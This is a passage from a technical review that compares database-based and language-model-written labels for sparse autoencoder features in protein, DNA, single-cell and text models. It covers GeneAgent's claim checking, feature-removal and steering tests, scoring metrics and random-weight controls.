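Wang and colleagues tested GeneAgent on 1,106 gene sets that already had names. To keep it from simply looking up the answers, they blocked the tool that searches the Gene Ontology when the gene sets came from there, and did the same for one other source. Their baseline was GPT-4 without the lookups, using a prompt from Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*. They scored each name by its similarity in meaning to the correct one, with 1 as the maximum:

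| Source of gene sets | Number | GeneAgent | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 1,000 | 0.705 | 0.689 |
| Proteins in cancer (NeST) | 50 | 0.761 | 0.708 |
| Molecular Signatures Database | 56 | 0.736 | 0.722 |

The average improvement is less than 0.02, but GeneAgent produced more very close matches than GPT-4. It had 170 names that scored above 0.9, compared with 104 for GPT-4, and 15 perfect scores, compared with 3.

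GeneAgent produced 15,903 claims in this test. It marked 84% of those it checked as supported, 1% as partially supported and 8% as refuted, and gave no clear verdict on the other 7%. At least one claim lacked full support in 794 gene sets, and GeneAgent revised its output for 703 of them.

Two experts then reviewed its verdicts on 132 claims from ten of the cancer gene sets and judged 122 of them (92%) correct. NIH (2025), the US medical research agency where the system was developed, presents this as evidence that GeneAgent minimizes hallucinations. However, the experts judged each verdict against the evidence that GeneAgent had retrieved. If GeneAgent queried an unsuitable database but read the record correctly, its verdict could still count as correct. The 92% therefore measures how well GeneAgent reads the evidence it retrieves, which is only part of checking a claim.

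GeneAgent also gave two of seven gene sets from mouse melanoma cells exactly the right names. But the correct names were pathways from KEGG, a database that GeneAgent can query. Wang and colleagues don't describe blocking access to KEGG for this test.

Looking up claims can catch an invented gene function when the records contradict it, but it less reliably catches a label that is true and too broad. Among the Gene Ontology sets where GeneAgent's name scored between 0.7 and 0.9, 303 of 402 names were closer to a more general term than to the correct one. A database would tend to support such a name, because genes involved in a specific process are also involved in the general one. A label can also be too narrow. GeneAgent labeled one melanoma set "cytosolic ribosome", which covered only 13 of its 49 genes and left out the mitochondrial ribosome genes.

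A lookup used on model features would also miss labels that are true of the genes but misleading about the feature. For example, GeneAgent would probably support Kendiukhov's "B cell activation" label even though the cells weren't B cells. To catch the mistake, someone would have to compare the label with the feature's activity, as Jedryszek and Crook did when they turned descriptions of Boltz-1 features into testable predictions.

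### When the database is silent

Suppose an explainer claims that a group of genes helps cells respond to copper, and no database record supports or contradicts the claim. The claim could be made up or a real discovery. GeneAgent has no verdict category for this case, and Wang and colleagues found that it sometimes rejected a correct name because its databases were too limited. This would be a serious problem for labeling features, because an explainer is most useful for features that match no database term.

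When the tool runs first but adds nothing relevant to the prompt, the language model relies on what it learned in training, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge about their own system. The finished label may not show which parts came from the tool and which from the model.

One solution is to let the language model choose only from terms that a tool has found. *Knowledge-guided contextual gene set analysis with large language models* (Wang, Day and colleagues, 2026) does this with cGSA, a later system from the GeneAgent group. cGSA groups the genes, runs an enrichment test on each group, and asks GPT-4o to select the pathways that fit the researcher's experiment. On 102 gene sets, it scored 0.879 on a combined measure of accuracy and coverage, 37% higher than GPT-4o alone but only 5% higher than the enrichment tool Enrichr. GPT-4o mainly shortened the list, from an average of 107 pathways with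 Enrichr to 15. Unlike cGSA, the other methods also had no description of the experiment to work from. cGSA can't be relied on to identify a function missing from its databases.

*An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test whether a set of genes fits a proposed function that no database lists. A language model writes descriptions of the genes from sentences in published research. An embedding model then converts those descriptions, and a description of the function, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A statistical test on the similarities between these lists indicates whether the genes fit the function.

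With the two best embedding models, the test accepted 95.2% to 98.4% of true associations and rejected 72.7% to 84.3% of false ones. If it did as well on 50 real and 50 invented functions proposed by an explainer, it would accept about 48 of the real ones and 8 to 14 of the invented ones. This is good enough to decide which proposals to investigate first, but not to accept a label on the test alone. The test also needs published research about the genes, so it is of little use for genes that nobody has studied.

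A simpler improvement would be to add a "no record" verdict and keep it in the label. A feature might then be labeled "DNA replication (supported); response to copper (no record)", and a biologist would know which claim still needs an experiment.

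## The case for requiring an intervention before trusting a label

Suppose a feature fires on every zinc-binding cysteine, but switching it off changes none of the protein model's predictions. The label "fires on zinc-binding cysteines" would be accurate, but it would be wrong to infer from it that the model uses the feature to account for zinc.

Supporters of interventions think that people can mistake a feature's label for an account of what the feature does in the model, whether the label comes from a tool or a language model. *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding biological information in a model's activations doesn't show how the model uses it in later predictions. Liu and Deng add that a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct everything in the activations, including whatever the model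 needs for its own calculations. Some features may therefore have a function that can't be inferred from the inputs that activate them.

### Switching a feature off

The two-neuron example from the first section shows how to remove a feature. The activations were (−0.8, 1.84), and only feature 2 was on, with a strength of 2. To remove it, a researcher subtracts 2d₂ = (−1, 1.74), which leaves (0.2, 0.1), and runs the rest of the model on the result. In steering, the researcher instead sets a feature to a high value and looks at what the model produces.

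SAGE wrote test sentences, and Claye and colleagues swapped gene values, to find out what makes a feature fire. Those experiments changed the model's input, whereas an intervention changes the feature itself to test what its firing does.

Removing almost anything disturbs a model a little, so the effect of removing a feature needs to be compared with a control. Liu and Deng took features whose directions push Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 toward a recognizable word. They paired each one with a feature of similar size that fired at the same position in the same layer but had no such word. They removed each feature and measured the change in the model's score for the associated word. The change was larger for the word feature in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for word features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls.

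### Ring closures in a molecule model

Varadi and colleagues, who used SMARTS searches to label features in their molecule-writing model, also found a case in which what a component is associated with differs from what the model uses it for. The components were attention heads rather than SAE features. An attention head is a part of a layer that draws information from earlier tokens, dividing its attention among them.

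In SMILES, cyclohexane is written C1CCCCC1, where the first "1" opens the ring and the second closes it. The model has to retain the first "1" until it writes the second. Varadi and colleagues measured how much of each head's attention went to the matching opening digit when a ring closed. They also removed heads one at a time and checked how many of 10,000 generated molecules were valid. For each removal, they measured how much it weakened the model's preference for the correct ring digit, compared with its effect on other tokens.

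| Head removed (layers count from 0) | Attention to the matching digit | Loss of preference for the correct digit | Valid molecules after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, head 7 | 30.7% | 0.51 | 79.6% |
| Layer 1, head 2 | 3.3% | 4.98 | 25.4% |
| Random heads, average of 10 | not reported | not reported | 90.3% |

Removing the second head does far more damage than removing the first, but someone labeling heads by what they attend to would call the first one the ring-closing head and overlook the second. Varadi and colleagues call the first head a pointer and the second a writer. The writer is in an earlier layer, so the pointer can't be passing it the digit's location at the same step.

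A molecule can be invalid for many reasons, so the 25.4% figure alone doesn't show that the writer closes rings. The large effect on the correct digit is better evidence for that. The pointer's result is harder to interpret. Removing the pointer left 10.7 percentage points fewer valid molecules than removing a random head did on average, but Varadi and colleagues don't say how much the results varied across the ten random heads. They suggest that the model has other ways to find the digit. If so, the pointer may help find the digit whenever it is present, and other parts may take over when it is removed. A small effect from a removal is therefore weaker evidence than a large one.

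Attention was a better guide for branches. One head gave 49.0% of its attention to the matching parenthesis, and removing that head left 63.7% of molecules valid.

The same model also represents how many more bonds an atom can form. A simple classifier could read this number from the layer 3 activations with 99.08% accuracy. When Varadi and colleagues added the classifier's direction to the activations, double and triple bonds became more likely and single bonds less likely, so the direction does affect the model's output. But despite the classifier's accuracy, adding its direction seldom changed which bond the model chose.

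### Two tests of the single-cell atlas

Kendiukhov's enrichment tests matched 43,241 of Geneformer's 82,525 features to at least one database term. He followed them with two very different experiments.

In the first, he picked 50 features with many annotations from layer 11 and set each one to zero in 200 cells. He then compared the change in Geneformer's output at the genes named by the feature's label with the change at all other genes. For the median feature, the labeled genes changed 2.36 times as much as the others. The ratio was above 2 for 30 features and above 10 for six.

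Part of that ratio comes from the labeling method. Each feature was labeled from the genes on which it was most active, and removing it has the most direct effect there. A harder test would compare the labeled genes with other genes on which the feature is equally active.

The ratios also don't show how large the effects were. The highest ratio, 114.5, was for a feature labeled as restraining cell differentiation. Removing it lowered the scores of its genes by 0.208 and barely affected the rest. A feature labeled "mitotic spindle microtubules" had a ratio of only 7.6, although removing it lowered the scores of its genes by 2.799, about 13 times as much. Removing another feature with the same label raised the scores by 0.672, so the label doesn't show that the two features have opposite effects.

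The same experiment found nothing on scGPT, where the median ratio was 0.98 and no feature exceeded 2. Kendiukhov no longer had the cells' real gene activity for this model and entered 1 for every gene instead, so the result is weak evidence about scGPT.

His second experiment used existing data from CRISPRi, a laboratory technique that turns down a chosen gene in living cells. For each of 100 genes, he took 20 cells in which researchers had turned down that gene and looked for features whose activity differed from that in untreated cells. Of the 100 genes, 48 code for transcription factors with known targets in the TRRUST database. If Geneformer had learned which genes a factor controls, turning down the factor should change features associated with those genes.

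Turning down a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases. But the responding features matched the factor's known targets for only 3 of the 48 factors (6.2%), far below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as his criterion for success. He then tried an SAE trained on immune, kidney and lung cells as well as the original leukemia cells. With that SAE, 5 of the 48 passed, and none of the original three was among them. An uncorrected test at the usual 5% level would pass two or three of 48 factors by chance, so these successes may not mean anything.

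Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control which. That is probably right, though 20 cells per gene is a small sample and TRRUST lists only a fraction of real targets. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues warn that such conclusions depend strongly on the biological reference and the baseline. They simulated cells with 128 genes whose control network they had specified, so that they would have a reference they could trust.

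The CRISPRi experiment and the first one answer different questions. Kendiukhov's *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (2026) distinguishes causes inside the model from causes inside the cell. Geneformer could rely heavily on a feature and still get the biology wrong. The CRISPRi result therefore counts against a label such as "targets of GATA1" when it is read as a claim that the model has learned which genes GATA1 controls, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't use the feature.

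In this later study, Kendiukhov removed 120 Geneformer features one at a time and recorded how every feature in the later layers changed. When both the removed feature and the affected one had labels, they shared a database term 52.4% of the time, compared with 8.5% when he shuffled the terms. But he had chosen the 120 for the quality of their annotations. When he instead drew 20 features at random from those with adequate annotations, two draws gave 21.5% and 26.3%, so choosing well-annotated features had roughly doubled the apparent agreement. The 50 features in his earlier removal test also had many annotations, so those results may be too favorable as well.

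He also used the removals to predict whether turning down one gene would raise or lower the activity of another. In the leukemia cells, the predictions got the direction right 52.08% of the time. Chance would give about 52.06%, because most of the predicted changes and slightly more than half of the measured ones were decreases. The predictions beat chance by 0.89 percentage points for pairs in which experiments had shown the first gene's protein binding near the second gene. The results again depended on the reference, as the gene pairs linked by the removals were 1.12 times as common in TRRUST as chance would predict, but 2.06 times as common in a set of binding experiments that included the same type of cell.

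### Binding features in DNA models

Ali's July 2026 study is the best-controlled test of this kind. It covers three transcription factors (CTCF, GATA1 and REST) in two DNA models, Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2. Ali found hundreds of spurious features when matching against weight matrices, caused mainly by repetitive DNA and by the share of G and C in a sequence. A feature that responds to any GC-rich DNA will appear to detect every GC-rich motif.

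Ali solved this by matching sequences for composition and using data on where each protein binds, which a motif scanner can't supply. Ali then removed individual features while the model was running and measured how much its predictions shifted. In each of the six combinations of factor and model, 7 to 14 of the 15 tested features passed.

Two controls make this result more convincing than Kendiukhov's removal test. Ali scrambled the binding labels to check whether any grouping of sequences could pass the test, and removed randomly selected features to check whether removing any feature would produce the effect. Neither control gave a detectable signal. However, up to eight of the 15 features in a combination failed, so the intervention was still necessary even though the features had been chosen carefully by association.

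Both models learned to predict missing pieces of DNA, not protein binding, so Ali's result means that the features influence which DNA the model predicts, in a way that depends on binding. The features could have this effect by detecting something that accompanies binding. *Learning In-Silico Maps of Transcription Factor Binding and Cooperativity interactions* reports that genomic models often predict a factor's binding from a broad set of motifs that occur together. A feature labeled "GATA1 binding" might therefore pass the removal test while responding to a motif that often occurs with GATA1's.

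Two other genomic studies paired annotation with interventions. *Hidden State Genomics* judged its matches with reference maps insufficient for causal claims and went on to test candidate features by intervening on them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* reports that steering with selected features closed 11.2% of a gap in the model's predictions, 4.5 times as much as a random comparison. The features clearly affected the model, but most of the gap remained.

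### Steering with labels from Stack Exchange

In text models, labels based on association have done surprisingly well in a causal test. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". The researchers ran Gemma 2 on posts from 11 forums and recorded the share of tokens in each post on which a feature fired. The feature counted as predicting the tag if that share exceeded a threshold.

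They scored the predictions with a version of F1 that adjusts for how common each tag is:

calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts that the feature picks out, FP the number of untagged posts it picks out, and FN the number of tagged posts it misses. The weight w on FP depends on the share of posts with the tag, and with Jørgensen and Hansen's settings it is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature picks out 80 of them along with 20 untagged posts. Its ordinary F1 is 160 / (160 + 20 + 20) = 0.80, but its calibrated F1 is 160 / (160 + 202 + 20) = 0.42. Jørgensen and Hansen think the heavy penalty on untagged posts helps because users often leave out a post's secondary topics. The penalty favors high thresholds, which select posts that are mainly about the topic.

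They dropped rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best matches. They tested each match by holding the feature at a high value on every token while Gemma 2 responded to 20 unrelated instructions. A language model judge rated each response for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the labeled concept.

On several forums, steering with these features performed nearly as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. It also did much better than SAE features had in an earlier test on the same benchmark, though asking the model to mention the topic still worked best. When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the filter for features likely to affect the output, performance fell only modestly. Labels chosen purely by association therefore usually named something that the feature could make the model write about.

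Better labels explain only part of the improvement. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their old Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain came from picking features that are easy to steer with. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the best steering strength for each feature, while the earlier test used one strength for all features.

Steering is also a different test from removal. Setting a feature to an unusually high value might make Gemma 2 write about baseball even if the feature has little influence at normal levels, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model. The judge looked for the topic in the label, so a feature that also made the model write about football or cricket could still get the top score.

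### What an untested label is good for

People who use labels based on association reply that many tasks don't depend on how the model uses a feature. A biologist who wants proteins with a certain kind of binding site only needs a feature that fires on those sites. The CMV enhancer label in *Decode-gLM* led researchers to contaminated reference data, and that discovery didn't depend on whether Nucleotide Transformer used the feature.

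*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* describes a medical use. Its researchers matched ESM-2 features to annotations such as "kinase domain" and "ATP binding site", then examined how the features changed when a mutation replaced one amino acid. The more positions at which a mutation pushed a feature below its normal level, the more function the protein lost in laboratory experiments, even though the method used no data from such experiments. For someone deciding which mutations to investigate, this agreement with experiments matters more than how ESM-2 uses the feature.

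Labels can also suggest which interventions to try. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression* (2024) presents a program that labels features of single-cell models with terms from biological catalogs, and reports that features from such models can be used to steer cells, within the model, toward a desired pattern of gene activity. Without labels, a researcher would have to choose features for steering almost at random. Kendiukhov treats many of the links from his removals as hypotheses too. About 80% of the links between labeled features connect processes that his reference databases don't link, and he expects that many of them only reflect genes that are active together.

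Testing every feature would also take a lot of computing. Kendiukhov's 120 removals took 7.5 hours on a laptop, or just under four minutes each. At that rate, testing all of Geneformer's features would take about seven months. A laboratory with many processors could do it much faster, but large text models have far more features and take more computing to run.

These replies are convincing for search and for generating hypotheses. For auditing, whether they hold depends on the claim. A feature that fires on contaminated DNA is enough to reveal the contamination. But if a feature labeled "sex" stays off, that isn't enough to show that the model ignores a patient's sex, because the model might get the same information from other features.

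### Why an intervention doesn't supply a name

Removing a feature produces a list of changes in the output, and someone still has to work out what those changes have in common. This is the original labeling problem, applied to outputs instead of inputs. In Kendiukhov's removal test, the database label determined which genes counted as the feature's own. Without that label, he would have had thousands of changed scores and no obvious way to separate the feature's genes from the rest.

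Researchers can sometimes identify a feature's role without finding a name for its content. Liu and Deng combined the SAE's weights with the model's to find features that direct attention in the next layer. For the median pair in each test, removing a feature that influences which earlier tokens a token attends to changed the relevant attention at least 43 times as much as removing a matched feature. Such a feature need not correspond to any recognizable word on the input or output side. The label "directs attention in head 5" might accurately describe what the feature does without describing its content.

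A feature can also need two descriptions. For example, a feature might fire on the word "not" and make the model more likely to write "but" a few words later. "Fires on 'not'" and "promotes 'but'" would both be correct, and removing the feature would test only the second. Even if removing it had no effect, the first would still accurately describe what makes the feature fire.

Labels also shape how researchers interpret a causal result. In one of Kendiukhov's examples, removing a Geneformer feature labeled "DNA damage response" weakens later features for DNA replication and for two steps of the cell cycle. He compares this to the way a cell detects damage and stops dividing. But the result means that the damage feature strengthens the features for division, which is the opposite of what a damage checkpoint does. A simpler explanation is that dividing cells use their repair and replication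 genes at the same time. The comparison with a checkpoint came from the features' labels, since the removal established only that the features are connected.

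## Which labels better predict when a feature fires

Researchers can test a feature's label by using it to predict where the feature fires on new inputs, whether or not the model uses the feature. Simon and Zou tested both kinds of label on ESM-2. They accepted a Swiss-Prot term if its F1 stayed above 0.5 on held-out proteins, while predictions from Claude's descriptions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the actual activations. These numbers measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of label predicts better.

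### Position and peak activity

The F1 score depends only loosely on where a feature fires, because recall is counted by domain and a feature needs to fire only once in each domain to get full recall. The correlation doesn't depend on position at all, because Claude predicted a single number for each protein, the feature's peak activity. The prompt also asked for a description that would predict which amino acids the feature fires on, but Simon and Zou scored only the peaks.

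According to Claude's description, for example, the glycosyltransferase feature fires around positions 280 to 450 of the protein chain. If the feature had fired at position 30 in all of those proteins instead, the description would still have had a correlation of 0.80, but the feature's F1 against recorded binding sites could have been zero.

The choice of test proteins matters too. In each of Claude's tests, the feature was silent on only about ten of the roughly 40 proteins. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 25,000 proteins, and a description fits all 100 but also fits 300 others. As a yes/no label, the description has a precision of 100 / 400 = 0.25. But a random sample of ten silent proteins would include any of those 300 only about one time in nine, so the correlation would usually be unaffected by these false positives, while an F1 score computed over all 25,000 proteins would count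 them all. However, the correlation also depends on how well a description predicts the strength of a feature's firing, while F1 treats all activations above its threshold the same.

Even two F1 scores can mean very different things. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* reports that a label for whole proteins gets an F1 of about 0.5 by chance under its shuffling test. For predictions about single residues, it uses the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Chance PR-AUC is about 0.01, because a feature fires on about 1% of the residues in a protein.

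| Score | What the label has to predict | Score by chance |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with recall by domain | Active residues, with one hit per domain enough | Near 0 for rare concepts |
| Correlation of peaks | Peak activity in each protein | 0 |
| F1 for whole proteins | Whether the feature fires anywhere in the protein | About 0.5 |
| PR-AUC for residues | Active residues | About 0.01 |
| Detection accuracy | Which passages activate the feature | 0.5 |

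A score can also be repeatable without being right. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran a standard test of language model descriptions five times on one SAE for Gemma 2. The scores averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The paper checked several other SAE tests against artificial data whose true features are known, but couldn't check this one because the artificial features have no meaning to describe.

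### Three barrels with one label

The three barrel features in ESM-2 share the database label for TonB-dependent receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611, but only the first is specific to these receptors. Someone who saw only the label would expect all three to behave the same way.

A good sentence would also name the other proteins on which the broad features fire. "Barrels in the outer membrane of bacteria, including TonB-dependent receptors" would predict activity in porins, which are barrel-shaped channels, while the database term implies no activity there. Claude wrote a similar description for another general barrel feature, naming both porins and TonB-dependent receptors, and it had a correlation of 0.85.

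For the specific feature, which had an F1 of 0.998, Claude's description had a correlation of only 0.73, about the median. Perhaps the feature's strength varies among the receptors in ways the description doesn't cover. Claude also placed the activity on the loops outside the cell, which bind the receptor's cargo. These loops connect the strands of the barrel, so this could be a correct refinement of the database term. Neither score measures this, because one hit anywhere in the domain satisfies the F1 rule and the correlation doesn't depend on position.

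*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* describes another case like the barrels, in which four ESM-2 features all matched the same ATPase domain in InterPro, a collection of protein databases. One fired on the two ends of a region rich in helices, another on the middle of that region, a third on the connecting stretches, and the fourth on the next group of helices. On the proteins they shared, about 81% of the comparisons showed no overlap in where the features fired.

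The researchers separated the four by training a small classifier for each feature to predict where it fires from the local shape of the protein chain, such as its curvature and twist. The classifiers for the four features did fairly well, with PR-AUC scores above 0.65, but those for most features did much worse. In the layer with the best results, about 82% of the features with a statistically significant link to local shape scored below 0.3, so local shape can be a poor predictor of where a feature fires even when the link is significant.

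Sentence descriptions need the same kind of test at the level of single residues. Jedryszek and Crook came close with Boltz-1 by splitting each description into a claim about the amino acid and a claim about its setting. All 17 descriptions they tested were right about the amino acid, which is unsurprising because the language model had seen those amino acids highlighted. To test the claims about setting fairly, they compared zinc-binding cysteines and histidines, for example, with other cysteines and histidines rather than with all residues. These claims, which add the detail that makes a sentence attractive, held in 11 of 16 cases. Some of the other five may also be true, because a few of the tests had little statistical power.

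### Why a correlation of 0.11 is hard to interpret

The correlation between a feature's Swiss-Prot score and the accuracy of Claude's description was 0.11, so match quality accounts for about 1% of the variation in accuracy. This is good evidence that Claude can describe a feature that has no matching term, but much weaker evidence that Claude can do without the database, because Claude also received names, families and written notes that the matching program didn't use. A feature with no matching term can still fire mainly on proteins whose names reveal the pattern.

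Claude also saw the test proteins' records, so with the description "fires on glycosyltransferases", it could make many correct predictions by looking for "glycosyltransferase" in each protein's name. This is a reasonable test for someone who works with well-studied proteins, but it doesn't show how the description would perform on a new protein with an empty record. One way to find out how much the description contributes would be to give Claude the same records with a description written for a different feature. Any remaining accuracy would come from the records.

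The 0.11 correlation is also between two unlike measures, one mostly reflecting position and the other peak strength, so even two excellent labels for the same feature might not score alike. The low correlation therefore doesn't show which label predicts better when both are available.

### A prophage label in 80 genomes

Published labels often come with a few striking examples, which may be the best ones. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to survey 3,575 genomics papers on interpretability methods of all kinds. Most reported one to three successes and typically disclosed no failures. A label should be tested on many inputs that the labeler didn't choose.

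*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested one well-known DNA feature this way. Evo 2's developers had linked the feature to prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterial genome. *LAMBDA* ran it on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature fired cleanly on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy throughout or fired here and there on DNA outside the prophages.

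They scored the feature with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four possible outcomes of a yes/no prediction:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the correct "yes" and "no" predictions, and FP and FN are the wrong ones. The score is 1 for perfect predictions, about 0 for guessing and −1 if every prediction is wrong. Suppose a genome has 1,000 stretches of DNA, 50 of them in prophages, and a feature fires on 50 stretches, including 33 of the right ones:

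MCC = (33 × 933 − 17 × 17) / √(50 × 50 × 950 × 950) = 0.64

The prophage feature's average MCC was 0.636. A classifier that Lindsey and colleagues trained on Evo 2's activations to distinguish viral from bacterial DNA scored 0.680, and the best traditional prophage tool scored about 0.79. A score of 0.636 is strong for a single feature that nobody trained to find prophages, and it shows that the label is more than a coincidence.

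However, the score was measured after the feature's signal had been processed. Lindsey and colleagues smoothed the signal along each genome, merged nearby hits and discarded weak ones. They did the same for the classifier, so the comparison is fair, but anyone who took each raw firing to mark a prophage would do worse. The score is also an average across genomes. The label works well on some and is of little use on others, and a biologist with one new genome wouldn't know in advance which kind it was.

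Some apparent errors may reflect gaps in the reference data. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 unannotated regions that at least two models had flagged, and judged 22 to be likely viral DNA and another 92 to be possibly viral. Many of the rest looked like other kinds of mobile DNA or had only a weak viral signal. If the feature also fires on some of these, "mobile DNA with virus-like genes" might predict its activity better than "prophage". A language model could propose that label from the firings outside known prophages, and researchers could then test it against a database of mobile elements.

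### When the label fits and the feature stays silent

A label can describe every input that activates a feature and still predict poorly when the feature fires, because the feature may not fire on many similar inputs. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens in Gemma 2. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a feature fired, with no description of the feature, and asked it for ten new, similar passages. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

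Most features did well, but of the 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on the usual test, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The real share may be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out features that fired too rarely or needed a long context. This removed about four fifths of their original sample and probably favored simple features.

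Flaws in the new passages don't explain why some failed to activate a feature. Raters who didn't know where each passage came from judged 79% of the non-activating passages indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the activating ones.

A description can score high despite this because of how the silent passages are chosen. Suppose a collection has 1,000 passages about watermelons, and a feature fires on 400 of them and on nothing else. A researcher tests the description "watermelons" on 50 firing passages and 50 silent ones drawn at random from the whole collection. The silent passages will almost certainly be about other subjects, so the description can get all 100 right. Comparing the feature with a tool that finds every mention of watermelons would give the feature a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.57. The low recall would be a clear sign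 that the description is too broad.

Domain tools have an advantage here because they can list all the places where a pattern occurs, including those where the feature doesn't fire. In Boltz-1, Jedryszek and Crook found a feature for the histidine in the His-Arg-Asp motif of kinases. It was 114 times as likely to fire on that histidine as on histidines in general, and in proteins that contain the motif, it fired on nothing else. But a sequence search found 23 copies of the motif in their data, and the feature had fired on only nine. The label "Fires on the histidine of the His-Arg-Asp motif" describes well what activates the feature, but it would wrongly predict that the feature fires on the other 14 copies. Counting recall by domain reduces this advantage of domain tools.

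Neither kind of label can fix an insensitive feature. Sometimes a feature for mathematics, for example, doesn't fire on algebra because a more specific feature fires instead. A better label would mention this exception, but language models often write descriptions that are too general. When Tian and colleagues added automated descriptions to the example passages in early trials, the new passages became less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too broad.

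### Scrambled models as a control

A label can score well even when the model hasn't learned what the label describes. Researchers can check for this by labeling features from a model with scrambled weights. In the scrambled ESM-2 that Simon and Zou used as a control, no feature matched a biological concept, but hundreds detected single amino acids. That makes sense, because a scrambled network still gives each amino acid its own pattern of activity.

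The result for text looks very different at first. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained and randomized versions of Pythia, a family of small text models. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with highlighted words. The scores were often similar for trained and randomized models, especially the larger ones. They fell to nearly chance level only when each word received new random numbers every time it appeared.

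Many features of the randomized text models responded to just one word or a few, so "fires on the word 'river'" could be an accurate label. These features resemble the amino acid detectors in the scrambled ESM-2. If Simon and Zou had counted single amino acids as biological concepts, their scrambled model would have had hundreds of matches too. Their list of concepts left out the easy patterns, whereas Heap and colleagues averaged the easy and hard ones together, so the two results don't show that database labels are reliable and language model labels aren't.

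Trained models have the same easy patterns. Jedryszek and Crook took the best feature in Boltz-1 for each concept they tested and found an average F1 of 0.84 for amino acids, 0.67 for structures such as helices, and 0.21 for functional annotations in Swiss-Prot. Anyone who reports a single average for all labels should therefore also report how much of that average a rule based on one word or one amino acid could achieve.

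Classifiers can sometimes detect a concept that isn't tied to a single token even when the model's weights are random. Lindsey and colleagues trained classifiers to tell viral from bacterial sequences in a balanced test on short pieces of DNA. The classifiers reached an MCC of 0.951 with activations from the trained Nucleotide Transformer and 0.583 with activations from a version with random weights. Simon and Zou found no functional matches with random weights, but that result may not carry over to DNA models, so each model needs its own random-weight control.

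The control in *RumiFold* replaces the trained SAE with an untrained dictionary but keeps the trained protein model. A much smaller share of the untrained dictionary's features had labels, which shows that training the SAE helped. This comparison doesn't show that the protein model had to learn anything for the labels to match.

### An experiment that would decide it

A direct comparison would give each feature both kinds of label and test them on the same prediction task. Boggust and colleagues did part of this for text. Their semantic regexes scored somewhat lower on detection than the better prose labels, but a language model wrote both the regexes and the prose.

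For proteins, much of the material already exists. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* points users to descriptions of about 16,000 features, and a program could match the same features to Swiss-Prot. Researchers would then choose test proteins unrelated to those used to produce either label. A program would use the database label and the positions recorded in Swiss-Prot to predict whether the feature fires at each residue. A language model would predict this from the description, the sequence, the structure and the same recorded positions.

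The test should include near misses, such as porins for a receptor-barrel label and cysteines that don't bind zinc for a zinc-binding label, and should report precision and recall separately. *FADE* (2025) warns that tuning a labeling method to a single measure can produce poor descriptions, and choosing a method by a single measure carries the same risk. The sample wouldn't have to be huge. If the difference in F1 between the two labels had a standard deviation of 0.3 across features, the average difference over 400 features would have a standard error of 0.3 / √400 = 0.015.

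The experiment would have to hide the names of the proteins and genes, because a language model can produce the answer from the name alone. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested this with tasks about single-cell data. Without seeing the data, Claude and GPT models were right 85% of the time when the gene names were visible, but only 22% and 20% of the time when the names were hidden. Those figures leave out one task in which the models recognized the study from its background and recalled its finding. So the experiment would also have to remove other clues, and ideally include newly sequenced proteins that aren't described in any language model's training data.

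Running everything twice, with and without the names, would show how much the names matter. *SeqMaestro* (2026) does this for a system that finds patterns in DNA and RNA. It ran each of two case studies twice with the same settings and data, once telling the language model which protein or tissues were under study and once withholding the names. *Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a related safeguard to features of the protein-folding model ESMFold, checking each label against measurements withheld from the language model when it wrote the label.

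If the descriptions predicted a feature's firing better than the database terms only when the protein names were visible, their advantage would come from what biologists have already written about those proteins. If they still predicted better with the names hidden, the extra detail in the sentences would be making them more faithful to the feature.

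## How many features each method can name, and which it misses

Researchers can run prediction tests only on features that already have a label, and Swiss-Prot supplies none for most ESM-2 features. A language model given some examples will write a description of almost any feature, but whether this gives explainers better coverage depends on what gets counted.

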